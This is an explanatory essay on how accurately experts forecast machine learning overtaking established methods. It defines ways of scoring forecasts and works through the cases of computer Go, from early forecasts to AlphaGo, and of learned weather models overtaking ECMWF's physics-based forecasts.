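# Expert forecasts of machine learning replacing established methods: which came too early, which came too late, and why

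## What it means for a forecast to be too early or too late

Since the 1950s, computer scientists have predicted when machines would do particular tasks better than the people or programs then doing them. AlphaGo beat a professional at the board game Go in October 2015, when forecasters still thought such a win was at least a decade away, according to Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master*. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that AI would outperform radiologists, the doctors who read medical scans, within five years, or ten at most. But *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports a US shortage of radiologists and a workforce about 10% larger than in 2016.

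An established method is whatever did a task before machine learning, whether a hand-written program, a physical simulation, or trained people, such as radiologists looking for tumours on chest X-rays. A learned method is a system whose behaviour comes mainly from training on data or playing against itself, and only to a small extent from hand-written rules. An example is a program that has learned to mark tumours on new X-rays by adjusting itself on thousands of labelled ones.

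### Four events that "displacement" can mean

People may mean any of four events when they say that a machine has displaced something, and these events can be years or decades apart. The learned method may outperform the older method or human experts on a test, for example by finding more tumours than a group of doctors on a fixed set of scans. It may beat the best humans or programs in competition under agreed conditions, as when a Go program beats a champion. It may enter routine use, for example in hospitals or weather services. Or it may end the older method or occupation, so that nobody maintains the old program or hires people for the job.

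One of these does not necessarily lead to the next. Spreadsheets entered routine use in accounting, and in the 1990s people expected them to replace accountants. The economist Christoph Herpfer told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the software took over the routine sums and accountants moved into advisory work. Spreadsheets are not a learned method, but their history shows that a tool can become universal in a profession without ending it.

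A forecaster's score also depends on which event counts as the forecast coming true. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) assessed 81 forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020. It counted a forecast as entirely true if anyone in the world had tested and qualified a working system, offered one for sale, or put one into operation, even as an experiment. It deliberately ignored how widely armies had adopted the technology, since that depends on whether a war breaks out. The forecasts did well by this standard. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* (2017) instead used sales to score the breakthroughs that *MIT Technology Review* had predicted, and only four of 40 had passed $10 billion. The two lists cover different technologies, so the difference in standards can't explain the whole gap, but a working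 device that few people buy would pass the military study's test and fail the sales test.

We therefore distinguish ability forecasts from use forecasts. An ability forecast is a prediction that a learned method will match or beat the established one on a stated task or test. A use forecast is a prediction that people will adopt the learned method in practice, or that it will replace the program or people now doing the work.

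A forecaster can predict both what machines will be able to do and how they will be used in the same paragraph, and readers may remember only half. Muehlhauser (2016), who checked the original sources of early AI predictions for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gives the example of Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field. In 1960 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. He went on to say that people would keep the jobs in which their advantage over machines was relatively greatest, including rough manual work, operating earth-moving equipment and some kinds of face-to-face service. People often quote the first claim as a prophecy of wholesale replacement. That forecast of ability was wrong by decades. His forecast of use, that people would still hold such jobs in 1980, was right, although machines had little effect on that outcome.

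### What counts as coming true, and when

Resolution criteria are the written conditions that decide whether and when a forecast has come true. Older forecasts often lack them. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, quotes a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Nobody can judge it without knowing what accuracy counts as reliable. Another 1964 forecast, of a central data store with "wide access", came true in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people. By contrast, a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 can be checked against measurements.

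When a forecast about learned methods comes true can depend on how it is interpreted. "AI will read scans better than radiologists" might come true when a program beats six doctors on one archive of chest X-rays, or only when a program beats specialists on every kind of scan in ordinary hospitals. A critic and a defender of the forecast can each choose the interpretation that suits them, and the two dates may be ten years apart.

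Whether a forecast was too early or too late depends partly on which date is counted as the forecast. A median forecast is the middle answer of a group, or the date by which one forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of having happened. It can differ from the single most likely year, as it did for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress published in 2025. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by the time the scenario came out, the median of one of its authors, Daniel Kokotajlo, for an "intelligence explosion" (a runaway in which AI systems improve AI) had moved to 2028. His most likely year was still 2027, and the scenario kept that date. Other members of the team had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. The median often falls after the most likely year in forecasts of things that have not happened yet, because the event can come only a little sooner than expected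 but much later. If the event comes after 2028, a critic who treats the year in the title as Kokotajlo's median will overstate how early his median was.

### Measuring the miss

Forecast error is the date forecast for an event minus the date it happened, so it is positive when the forecast was too late and negative when it was too early. If an event forecast for 2020 happens in 2015, the error is 2020 − 2015 = +5 years. If it happens in 2025, the error is −5 years.

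Counting years ignores how far ahead the forecaster was looking. The remedy is to divide the predicted wait by the actual wait:

ratio = (forecast date − date the forecast was made) ÷ (actual date − date the forecast was made)

In the example, the forecaster predicted a wait of 10 years and the actual wait was 5, so the ratio is 2. A ratio above 1 means the forecast was too late, a ratio below 1 means it was too early, and a ratio of exactly 1 means it was correct.

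The two measures can rank the same misses in opposite order. Suppose a second forecast, also made in 2010, puts an event in 2050 and it happens in 2040. The error is +10 years, twice the +5 of the forecast for 2020, but the ratio is only 40 ÷ 30, or about 1.3, against 2. Both measures are valid, and which one is more useful depends on the purpose. A hospital deciding how many people to train cares about years, since training takes a fixed number of them, while someone asking how well a forecaster judged the speed of progress will care more about the ratio.

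According to Kott and Perconti, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) counted a forecast as successful if the event missed the forecast year by no more than 30% of the predicted wait, in either direction. For a forecast of 2020 made in 2010, the window runs from 2017 to 2023, so an event in 2015 falls outside it. For a forecast of 2050 made the same year, it runs from 2038 to 2062, so an event in 2040 counts as a success despite being ten years early. Even with this allowance, which grows with the horizon, about 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded and only 14% of longer ones.

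Forecasters sometimes state their uncertainty as a ratio. I. J. Good, a British mathematician, guessed in 1959 that a really useful artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or about 13 to 30 years. By 1970 he expected a machine more intelligent than any person around 1994, and he gave the margin as plus or minus ten years rather than a ratio.

Errors in years also have a lopsidedness that matters for any claim about bias. An event can't happen before the forecast of it, so a forecast made five years ahead can be at most five years too late. It can be too early by any number of years. Simon said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. The machine that did it, IBM's Deep Blue, came in 1997, a date that Silver and Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo*, also give. The error is 1967 − 1997 = −30 years, and the ratio is 10 ÷ 40, or 0.25. No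 forecast with a ten-year horizon could ever miss by thirty years on the late side. A plain average of errors in years will thus tend to make a group of short-range forecasters look too early, even if they judged half of their cases too pessimistically. (Deep Blue, for that matter, relied on search and on rules that its engineers largely wrote, so Simon's forecast is about a machine beating people and doesn't show a learned method doing so.)

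### Forecasts that are still open

A forecast is unresolved if the event has not happened yet, so we cannot score it in full. We can still score some of these forecasts in part. If someone said in 2010 that an event would happen in 2020, and it still hasn't happened in December 2026, the error is −6 years at best and gets worse each year. The ratio of the predicted wait to the actual one is at most 10 ÷ 16, about 0.6, and will keep falling until the event happens.

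A forecast made in 2010 for 2050 can be proved too late before 2050, if the event happens, but it can't be proved too early until 2050 has passed. Among long forecasts that have not reached their date, the only ones with a final score are therefore those that were too late, and a collection built only from events that have happened will overrepresent them. Leaving out overdue forecasts adds to the distortion, because those were too early. The distortion can last a long time. The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked political experts questions reaching as far as 25 years ahead, and Muehlhauser notes that when Tetlock published the results in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due.

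A forecaster can grade a forecast before its deadline by comparing the actual pace of progress with the predicted pace, provided that the forecast gave intermediate steps as well as an outcome. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) does this for the team's own scenario, described above. Measured against the scenario's numbers for 2025, such as test scores, revenue and computing power, progress ran at roughly 65% of the predicted speed, which is equivalent to a wait ratio of 0.65. If progress continued at that speed, events that the scenario placed in 2027 would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. The grade is provisional and depends on the averaging method. The 65% figure averages by category, while averaging the individual predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

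### Scoring probabilities

Many forecasters give no date. They instead give a probability in answer to a question such as "Will a program win this competition by the end of next year?" If the answer was 20% and the program won, the forecast was not necessarily wrong, because events with a 20% chance happen one time in five. A forecaster who gives 20% to each of fifty separate events has made no mistake if ten of them occur. Muehlhauser observes that being right half the time shows overconfidence in a forecaster who claimed 90% confidence but not in one who claimed 50%, and that most old long-range forecasts come with no stated confidence.

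So the score has to cover many questions together. The usual choice is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Here is a made-up forecaster with three questions about learned methods:

| Question | Probability | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will one win a certain test by the deadline? | 0.2 | 1 | (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 |
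| Will one beat the best program by the deadline? | 0.7 | 1 | (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 |
| Will hospitals use one routinely by the deadline? | 0.1 | 0 | (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 |

The sum is 0.74, and dividing by three gives a Brier score of about 0.247. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. Answering 50% to every question would score 0.25, so this forecaster did barely better than that. Nearly all of the score comes from the 20% forecast, because squaring makes large errors count far more than small ones. A forecast of 60% instead would have lowered the score to about 0.087.

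The meteorologist Glenn Brier's original 1950 version of the score adds up the gaps for both "yes" and "no". The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* shows that this exactly doubles the result on yes-or-no questions, so scores from the two versions can't be compared directly. Under the original version, the forecaster above would get 0.493, and a forecast of 50% would get 0.5. Easy questions also produce good scores, so a lower number on one set of questions doesn't prove more skill than a higher number on another.

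A Brier score also doesn't show whether forecasters lean early or late. For questions with a deadline, comparing the average probability with the share of events that happened does show this. Forecasters expect events too late if their probabilities run too low, and too early if they run too high. In the table, the average probability is 33%, but two of the three events happened, so the forecasts leaned late. Three questions are too few to show a habit.

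### Four views of the record

Experts may generally predict that learned methods will succeed later than they do, as happened with Go, or earlier, as Hinton seems to have done with radiologists. A single habit of mind could explain both errors if experts tend to predict too late a date for when a method will be able to do a task and too early a date for when it will be put to use. Or experts may have no constant bias, as Fye and colleagues found for technology forecasts in general, which overestimated the wait as often as they underestimated it.

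## The view that experts predict too late: the game of Go

One view of past forecasts is that experts' knowledge leads them to expect learned methods later than they arrive. Someone who has worked on a method for twenty years knows in detail where it fails. When a journalist asks for a date, that person estimates when the failures should be gone from how quickly they are shrinking. The estimate can be good as long as the method stays the same, but it will be too late if another group solves the task by different means. The specialist may also be slow to notice the new method, since it succeeds at a step that specialists had learned to consider hopeless.

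Go fits this view better than most cases because several people who knew the game or its programs publicly gave dates and reasons beforehand. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever surrounds more of the board wins. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the paper that introduced AlphaGo, gives about 250 legal moves per position and 150 moves per game, against 35 and 80 in chess. That makes roughly 10^360 possible sequences of moves in Go and 10^123 in chess. No computer can search them all in either game, so a program has to stop partway and judge who is ahead. In chess, counting pieces is a good guide. In Go, the worth of a stone depends on whether the opponent will eventually capture it, which may not become clear for dozens of moves.

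### Forecasts from 1994 to 2007

David Levy, a Scottish chess champion who worked on game-playing programs for most of his adult life, had a very good record of forecasting computer chess. In 1968 he bet £500 that he would not lose a match to a computer within ten years, and he won the bet. He later named 1997 as the first year in which a program would beat a reigning world champion, and Deep Blue did so that year. He recalled in HuffPost UK's *The Games Computers Play* that he had been telling people since about 1994 that programs would not reach world-champion level in Go until about 2035.

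Levy's reason was that strong Go players can't explain their own judgment. They can see that one side has "better shape" but can't define it, and Levy did not see how programmers could encode knowledge that experts couldn't put into words. This was a sound argument about hand-written rules, but it doesn't apply to a program that learns from the moves themselves, because nobody has to explain them. Levy's forecast for chess was exactly right because the method of the 1970s was the one that eventually succeeded. A different method succeeded at Go, and Levy's forecast there was off by nineteen years.

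The best-known Go forecast appeared in the *New York Times* in July 1997, two months after Deep Blue's win. Piet Hut, an astrophysicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and a fan of the game, said that "it may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go", and perhaps longer. Retellings often omit his name, as the article quoted in *Notch one more for computers* does, and readers then take the remark for the judgment of the AI field. It shows how far off the goal looked to an educated player when the best programs struggled against novices, but it is weak evidence of what AI researchers thought.

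Feng-Hsiung Hsu, one of Deep Blue's builders, was much more hopeful. In *Cracking Go* (IEEE Spectrum, 2007), he wrote that engineers could build a world-champion-level Go machine within ten years by searching enormous numbers of positions, the method that had worked in chess. He estimated that known shortcuts for skipping bad lines of play would let a machine as fast as Deep Blue look 12 moves ahead in Go. He expected newer chips, 480 of them working in parallel, and ten more years of hardware progress to make the machine about a million times faster than Deep Blue, which he thought was enough to evaluate the resulting positions properly.

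Hsu also accused the leading Go programmers of something close to the error described above. He wrote that they belittled brute force, just as computer-chess experts had done forty years earlier. But Hsu was also attached to one method. Some Go programmers had begun to use random sampling, known as Monte Carlo methods. Wired's *The Mystery of Go* (2014) quotes Hsu's speculation that these "won't play a significant role" in a machine that could beat the best humans. AlphaGo later combined this kind of sampling with neural networks, so Hsu was nearly right about the date but wrong about the method.

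### What the specialists were extrapolating

Monte Carlo tree search uses the results of random games to estimate how good a position is, so the program doesn't have to judge the position directly. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014), in *Go-bot*, describe how they used the technique in their program, Fuego. From the current position, the program plays random legal moves for both sides until the game ends, records who won, and repeats this many thousands of times. If random play after move A leads to a win 73% of the time and after move B only 54%, A is probably better. The program stores these counts in a tree of possible moves. Each round, it follows the tree to a promising position, plays one random game from there, updates the win counts along the path, and adds one new position to the tree. Promising moves get more visits, so the tree grows deepest along them.

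The technique also made progress easier to predict. Before 2006 the best Go programs gained little from faster computers, according to the *British Go Journal* article on AlphaGo, but the new ones got stronger with every increase in computing power. In 2008 MoGo, running on an 800-node supercomputer, beat an 8-dan professional (the top professional rank is 9-dan) with a nine-stone handicap, meaning nine free moves at the start. Another program, Zen, rose from 1-dan amateur in 2009 to 5-dan in 2012 on a popular Go server. *Zen19 is now at 5-dan in Go* lists the yearly ranks, with the comment that there was no principled reason for the gains to stop. In March 2013 Rémi Coulom's program Crazy Stone beat the former Japanese champion Yoshio Ishida with only four handicap stones.

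The handicap that programs needed to beat professionals fell from nine stones in 2008 to four in 2013, and a straight line through those two points reaches zero in 2017. That estimate was closer to the truth than the specialists' judgment a year later, although two games against different opponents on different hardware are weak evidence of a trend. By 2014 progress had slowed, and the handicap was still four stones. When the Wired reporter asked Coulom that spring when a machine would win without a handicap, he answered "maybe ten years" and added that he did not like to make predictions. The reporter thought that ten years might be too optimistic.

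Schaeffer and colleagues, writing two months later, gave no date but expected programs to match the grand masters "eventually", by adding a little Go knowledge to the random play. They had found it best to skip evaluating positions entirely, and they ended the article by looking forward to a possible "triumph of ignorance". They also reported that programs meant to teach themselves arbitrary games had so far had no real success. They knew that evaluating positions was the hard step and had a good method for avoiding it, but DeepMind solved that step fifteen months later. Their article is probably the clearest published support for the idea that specialists mistake the limits of their method for limits of the task.

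### How AlphaGo changed the method

DeepMind, a London company that Google had bought in 2014, kept the search tree but replaced much of what guided it with neural networks, which are programs with millions of adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers so that the network's output fits the examples. The networks processed the board as a 19-by-19 image, much as other networks process photographs.

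The team first trained a policy network, which gives a probability for each legal move in a position. It learned from 30 million positions in games on the Go server to predict the move that the strong human player had chosen. It was right 57.0% of the time on positions it had not seen, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier result from another group. Small improvements in this accuracy made the network a much stronger player.

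The second stage used self-play to train the policy network to win rather than to imitate people. A copy of the network played against earlier versions of itself, and after each game the training adjusted its weights to make the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. The new network beat the original in more than 80% of their games. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source program, even though Pachi simulated 100,000 games for every move and the network looked no moves ahead. The best earlier network trained only on human games had won 11% against Pachi.

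The team next trained a value network to estimate the winner from an unfinished position, which the Monte Carlo programmers had learned to avoid doing. When trained on complete human games, the network memorised them, and its error was 0.19 on those games but 0.37 on new ones. Successive positions in a game differ by a single stone and share the same result, so thousands of examples were equivalent to far fewer independent ones. The team then generated 30 million self-play games and trained the network on one position from each, which gave errors of 0.226 on the training data and 0.234 on new games. A single evaluation by the value network was almost as accurate as playing out many games with the strong policy network, and it took 15,000 times less computation.

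In a real game, AlphaGo combined these parts in a tree search. At each position in the tree it followed the move with the highest value of

Q + u, where u is proportional to P ÷ (1 + N).

Q is the average result so far of the simulations that went through the move, P is the probability that the policy network gave it, and N is the number of visits. The program therefore tries plausible moves early, and drifts towards those that have turned out well. On reaching a new position it scored the position in two ways, by the value network (v) and by playing one fast game to the end (z), and mixed them:

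V = (1 − λ)v + λz.

AlphaGo played best when it gave equal weight to the value network and the random games (λ = 0.5). But it was stronger than every other program even when it ignored the random games and relied on the value network alone (λ = 0). Search still mattered a great deal. It used the policy network trained on human moves rather than the stronger one trained by self-play, presumably because people consider a wider range of good moves.

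On a single machine, DeepMind's AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against the other leading programs. Even when it gave its opponents four handicap stones, it won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone and 86% against Zen. In October 2015 a larger version, running on 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips, beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0. On the Computer-go mailing list, one Go programmer wrote that the value network did "what computer go failed at for over 20 years". Another pointed out that a member of the list had already posted about training a network on win rates the previous February.

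### Betting on Lee Sedol

The news of the Fan Hui match came out in January 2016, together with the announcement that AlphaGo would play Lee Sedol, the strongest player of his generation, in March. Jonathan Schaeffer, who had written the program that solved draughts, told Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat* that he expected Lee to win. He was thinking of Deep Blue, which started to beat grandmasters regularly in 1989 but took eight more years to beat the chess champion. He thought AlphaGo might beat the top human player within a year or two. David Fotland, who wrote another Go program, called the leap in performance "completely unexpected" in Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time*, but he too expected Lee to win. Lee also expected to win, Oremus (2016) reported in *A Computer Has Beaten a Human Champion at Go. What Next?*. AlphaGo won four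 of the five games.

This mistake had a different source from the earlier ones. By January everyone had seen the new method, but Schaeffer and Fotland were judging the October version of the program, which had since been replaced. The open question was how much the program had improved. Fan Hui was a 2-dan player ranked between 600th and 700th in the world, according to two French researchers, Marie-Liesse Cauwet and Olivier Teytaud, in CNRS News' *Human vs Machine*. DeepMind's engineers agreed that the October version would have lost to Lee, but they said the current one was much stronger, and only they could test it. Cauwet and Teytaud therefore allowed that DeepMind's optimism might prove justified.

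One outsider, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, made a better forecast using DeepMind's published figures. Brundage extended the relation between computing power and playing strength in the AlphaGo paper to the thinking time of the coming match. This put AlphaGo at about Lee's level even without improvements to the program. In a post of 28 February 2016, *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, Brundage gave AlphaGo a very good chance of winning.

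### The objection that nobody had asked the experts

The same post contains the main objection to using Go as proof that experts are too late. The AlphaGo paper calls a win over a professional "a feat previously thought to be at least a decade away", and newspapers repeated the figure, but Brundage knew of no rigorous attempt to find out what experts thought. Much of the evidence for the decade consists of people describing their field's expectations after they had heard the result. Victoria Krakovna, an AI researcher, said that many experts had not expected the win in the next decade, and IBM's Francesca Rossi said that researchers had not expected it so soon, both in Conn (2016), *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?*. Toby Manning, who refereed the Fan Hui match, remembered a feeling that it would take another ten years or so. These people were probably honest and may well have been right, but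 memories collected in the week of a surprise are not forecasts. (The large 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers did ask about Go, though only after the Lee match and about a harder feat.)

Some people had expected the win soon. Early in 2015 Brundage asked Michael Bowling, whose group had essentially solved a form of poker, how long superhuman Go would take, and Bowling said five years at most. One participant in a gathering of game-AI experts at about the same time reported that people there generally agreed a concerted effort by Google or a similar company could speed things up. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita, who wrote a Go program, had extended the trend in program strength and predicted superhuman play in four years. His is the only forecast in the list extrapolated from measurements of Go strength, and people repeat it far less often than the hundred-year remark.

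Brundage also argued that AlphaGo's leap looked larger than it was. Fifteen to twenty people built AlphaGo, while Facebook's rival program had a team of one or two. AlphaGo's largest version used 280 graphics chips. On one chip it would have rated only slightly above Crazy Stone and Zen, and extra hardware alone raised it from strong amateur to professional level. The other programs were also adding neural networks, and an experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7-dan amateur in January 2016. These points are fair, but hardware can't explain the whole leap. Without search, AlphaGo's policy network played at the level of programs that simulated many thousands of games for each move, and no amount of extra hardware would have given those programs a value network.

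Levy similarly said of his own mistake that he had not accounted for Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, deciding to take on Go. A forecast date for a technical achievement rests on unstated assumptions about who will work on it and with how much money. Coulom's estimate of ten years may have been reasonable for a field of very small teams.

There is also evidence that researchers knew what was missing. A 2012 textbook on reinforcement learning, the kind of training AlphaGo used in self-play, said that such methods could hardly be used well for Go because a value function, a rule that scores positions, was too hard to represent and learn accurately. It recommended research into methods that could learn accurate value functions for complex games and still run fast. A reader could conclude from this passage either that learning did not work for Go or that one specific component was missing,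 which AlphaGo's value network later provided.

### How late the forecasts were

The table below gives the error and ratio of each forecast. A positive error or a ratio above 1 means the forecast was too late. All forecasts are compared with the date of AlphaGo's win over Lee in March 2016, except Coulom's. His question was about winning without a handicap, so his forecast is compared with the date of Fan Hui's defeat in October 2015.

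| Forecaster | Made | Forecast | Error (years) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levy | about 1994 | champion level around 2035 | +19 | 1.9 |
| Hut | July 1997 | a hundred years or longer | at least +81 | at least 5.4 |
| Hsu | 2007 | champion level within ten years | at most +1 | at most 1.1 |
| Yamashita | 2011 | superhuman in four years | −1 | 0.8 |
| Coulom | May 2014 | "maybe ten years" | +8.6 | 7.1 |
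| Bowling | early 2015 | superhuman in five years at most | at most +4 | at most 5 |
| Schaeffer | January 2016 | within a year or two | +0.8 to +1.8 | 6 to 12 |

If Coulom meant a win over a player of Lee's class, his error falls to +8.2 years and his ratio to 5.5. Hsu, Bowling and Schaeffer gave latest dates, and the event happened before all of them, so their rows show the largest errors a critic could attribute to them. Schaeffer's ratio is high only because he made his forecast two months before the match, and his actual mistake was betting on Lee.

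Levy's ratio of 1.9 in the table understates his mistake. That ratio is respectable for a forecast made in 1994, but he kept to 2035 for two decades while programs went from losing to beginners to beating professionals with the help of a four-stone handicap. A forecast of 2035 made in 2014 has a ratio of more than 10. Levy had argued from a permanent feature of the game, that masters can't explain their moves, so the programs' improvement gave him no reason to change the date.

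The claim that Go fell a decade early therefore rests on one hedged guess by a leading specialist and many recollections. A few years early seems a better estimate. Even Brundage, who did the most to challenge the claim, thought AlphaGo might have been a few years ahead of the reported trend. Later results also suggest a smaller gap but don't settle the question. In July 2017 Zen and another program, CGI, each beat the 9-dan professional Chou Chun-hsun 2–0 without a handicap, according to computer-go.info. Their developers had by then had eighteen months to read DeepMind's paper, so we can't know when they would have reached this level on their own, but it is hard to believe it would have taken until 2024.

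The explanation based on method holds up better than the number. Levy, Hsu, Coulom and Schaeffer each based his forecast on a method of playing Go that the winning program either dropped or rebuilt, and none of them is on record as expecting a neural network that could judge a position. This did not always make the forecast late, though. Hsu was at most a year off because he assumed a serious engineering effort and a great deal of hardware, both of which DeepMind supplied.

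## Weather forecasts and protein structures: engineered scientific methods overtaken

Weather forecasting and protein structure prediction both relied on computer programs that scientists had improved for decades, and learned methods outperformed those programs between 2020 and 2023. It is fairly clear when the learned methods became better and when people began to use them, because they replaced programs and no profession had to give up its work. Several specialists published their doubts beforehand, so the evidence that they expected the change too late depends less on people's memories than it does for Go.

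### Two ways to calculate the weather

Numerical weather prediction, the established method, calculates future weather from the laws of physics. Schultz, Betancourt and colleagues describe the steps in *Can deep learning beat numerical weather prediction?* (2021). Satellites, weather stations, balloons and aircraft supply millions of measurements a day, but these leave much of the atmosphere unobserved. Data assimilation fills the gaps to produce an analysis, a complete estimate of the present weather on a grid of boxes covering the globe. The model then solves equations for the movement of air, mass and heat to find the state of each box a short time later, and repeats this until it reaches the forecast day. Approximate formulas represent clouds and other processes smaller than a box. A single ten-day forecast can take hours on a supercomputer with hundreds of nodes, according to *Accurate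 medium-range global weather forecasting with 3D neural networks*.

The usual benchmark is the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an organisation that many European states fund jointly. Medium-range forecasts cover a few days to about two weeks ahead.

A learned model skips the equations. Chantry (2023), a machine-learning specialist at ECMWF, summarised the training in a set of slides. Let x(t) be the state of the atmosphere at time t, F the neural network and Δt the time step, typically six hours. Training adjusts the network to make

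[x(t + Δt) − F(x(t))]²

as small as possible on average, and goes through the historical record about a hundred times. To forecast ten days ahead, the network takes its own output as the next input and repeats this 40 times. The record is nearly always ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that ECMWF made by running its physics model over old observations.

### What weather specialists expected

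Two ECMWF scientists, Peter Dueben and Peter Bauer, tried this in 2018 on a very coarse grid of about 500 km. A year later, more than 100 scientists met in Oxford to discuss machine learning in weather and climate modelling. They disagreed on whether a learned model would ever beat a conventional one. *Will machine learning replace conventional weather prediction models?* (Dueben, 2019) reported opinions from "certainly-yes" to "I-will-bet-my-house-against-it", and Dueben did not know either. In slides from the following year, Dueben (2020) answered "Unlikely…" when considering whether networks could replace the whole forecast system. The simulations were unstable, nobody knew how to make them more complex, and only about 40 years of data existed.

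Tim Palmer, an Oxford physicist who co-organised the 2019 workshop, was more definite. In *A Vision for Numerical Weather Prediction in 2030* (Palmer, 2020), he called it "extremely unlikely" that AI would replace physics models at medium range, and did not believe it would "ever compete seriously" at seven to ten days. He argued that a learned method needs past situations resembling the present one, and by one estimate it would take about 10^30 years of records to find two matching states of the northern hemisphere. He also argued that a forecast often depends on small features that account for little of the overall variation in the weather. A method trained on limited data would learn the dominant patterns and miss these features.

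In the same essay, Palmer wanted AI to take over the work of regional weather models, so he did not distrust AI in general. He thought those models should probably have no operational role by 2030. That forecast is partly a recommendation, and it cannot yet be judged.

Schultz and colleagues were more cautious. They found it "not inconceivable" that physics models would one day become obsolete, but thought that "a number of fundamental breakthroughs" had to come first. Existing attempts to replace the whole forecasting process covered a day or less, or only a few variables. Extreme events were too rare to learn from. A decade of data for any one place in Germany would contain fewer than ten episodes of very heavy rain. Networks also had no built-in rule that air can't appear or vanish, so they might produce physically impossible weather. The paper concluded that weather data needed approaches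 beyond those of image recognition, and that success would depend on building physical constraints into the networks. It gave no date for the replacement and left open whether it would ever happen.

ECMWF's planning followed the sceptics. The ten-year roadmap it published in January 2021 set thirteen milestones, none of them a learned forecast model. ECMWF planned to have at least five machine-learning applications in operational use in the second half of 2023, and expected machine learning to have improved many parts of its existing process by 2031. It set no scientific milestones because "it would not be credible to quantify breakthroughs". According to *The rise of machine learning in weather forecasting* (Chantry, Ben Bouallègue and colleagues, 2023), the learned models of those years were only as good as a very coarse version of the IFS, with a grid of around 200 km, so ECMWF judged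 them unlikely to become operational and therefore a poor investment.

Some specialists did expect replacement. In April 2022, Durran, Weyn and colleagues stated that goal in the title of *Toward Replacing Current NWP with Deep Learning Weather Prediction*. Durran, an atmospheric scientist, had been working on such models since before Palmer's essay.

### How quickly the learned models caught up

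The first competitive systems appeared in February 2022, a year after the paper by Schultz and colleagues. *Machine learning as game changer in forecasting* (Chantry, 2025) lists NVIDIA's FourCastNet and a model by Ryan Keisler that rivalled the American global model. In November Huawei released Pangu-Weather and claimed more accurate tropical cyclone tracks than the IFS. Google DeepMind's GraphCast followed in December and, by DeepMind's count, beat the IFS on 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and forecast length.

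ECMWF then ran the public models on its own archive and scored them with its own tools. Chantry and colleagues reported in June 2023 that the results agreed with the published scores. Pangu-Weather and the IFS made errors of similar size in six-day forecasts for Europe in the winter of 2022/23, and both failed badly on the same days in late January. Pangu-Weather predicted the tracks of cyclones in 2018 as well as the IFS did over the first five days. It also did well when scored against real observations and when both models started from the same analysis.

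Pangu-Weather forecast extremes poorly, as Schultz and colleagues had feared, but for a different reason. It predicted the position of cyclone Freddy correctly in 2023 but underestimated its winds. Chantry and colleagues traced this to the squared error in the training formula. Suppose a storm with 40 m/s winds is equally likely to hit town A or town B. A forecast of 40 for A and 0 for B has a squared error of 0 if it is right and 3,200 if it is wrong, or 1,600 on average. A forecast of 20 for both towns has an error of 800 either way. The network therefore learns to predict a weak storm wherever the storm might hit. A different training goal can correct this without more examples of storms.

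Weather forecasting turned out not to need approaches beyond image recognition, since Pangu-Weather is an adapted vision transformer, a type of network developed for images. Palmer's first argument probably failed because a network doesn't need to find past weather that matches today's across a whole hemisphere. Over six hours, the weather in one region depends mostly on conditions nearby, and each global map in ERA5 contains many such regions to learn from.

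Only Palmer's forecast can be scored, and only its minimum error can be calculated, because "ever" includes 2030, the year the essay was about. If learned models became serious competitors at that range with GraphCast in December 2022, the error is at least +7 years and the ratio at least 3.8. But Palmer was writing about the probability of extreme events, and the early models gave a single forecast without probabilities. A fairer date might be July 2025, when ECMWF put its learned ensemble, described below, into service. That makes the error at least +4.5 years and the ratio at least 1.9. Dueben, Schultz and colleagues and the roadmap expressed doubt without giving a date, so their forecast errors can't be calculated.

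*Inductive biases in deep learning models for weather prediction*, a 2023 review, describes a common view among experts that medium-range forecasting was too hard for machine learning and the physics models too strong to compete with. Palmer and Dueben had put this view in writing, whereas similar recollections about Go had little evidence to support them.

### Operational use since 2025

ECMWF started running its own learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), four times a day in October 2023, according to *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025). The planned small uses had come more slowly. ECMWF had announced only in June 2023 what it called its first operational use of modern machine learning, a network that monitors incoming observations, and the roadmap's target was five such uses by the end of that year.

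The AIFS became operational on 25 February 2025, 27 months after Pangu-Weather appeared. ECMWF (2025) reported that it outperformed physics models by up to 20% on many measures, including cyclone tracks, and used about 1,000 times less energy per forecast. An ensemble version followed on 1 July. It produces 51 slightly different forecasts, and the share that contain a storm gives the storm's probability. ECMWF again reported gains of up to 20%, though the AIFS ensemble ran at a lower resolution than the physics-based one.

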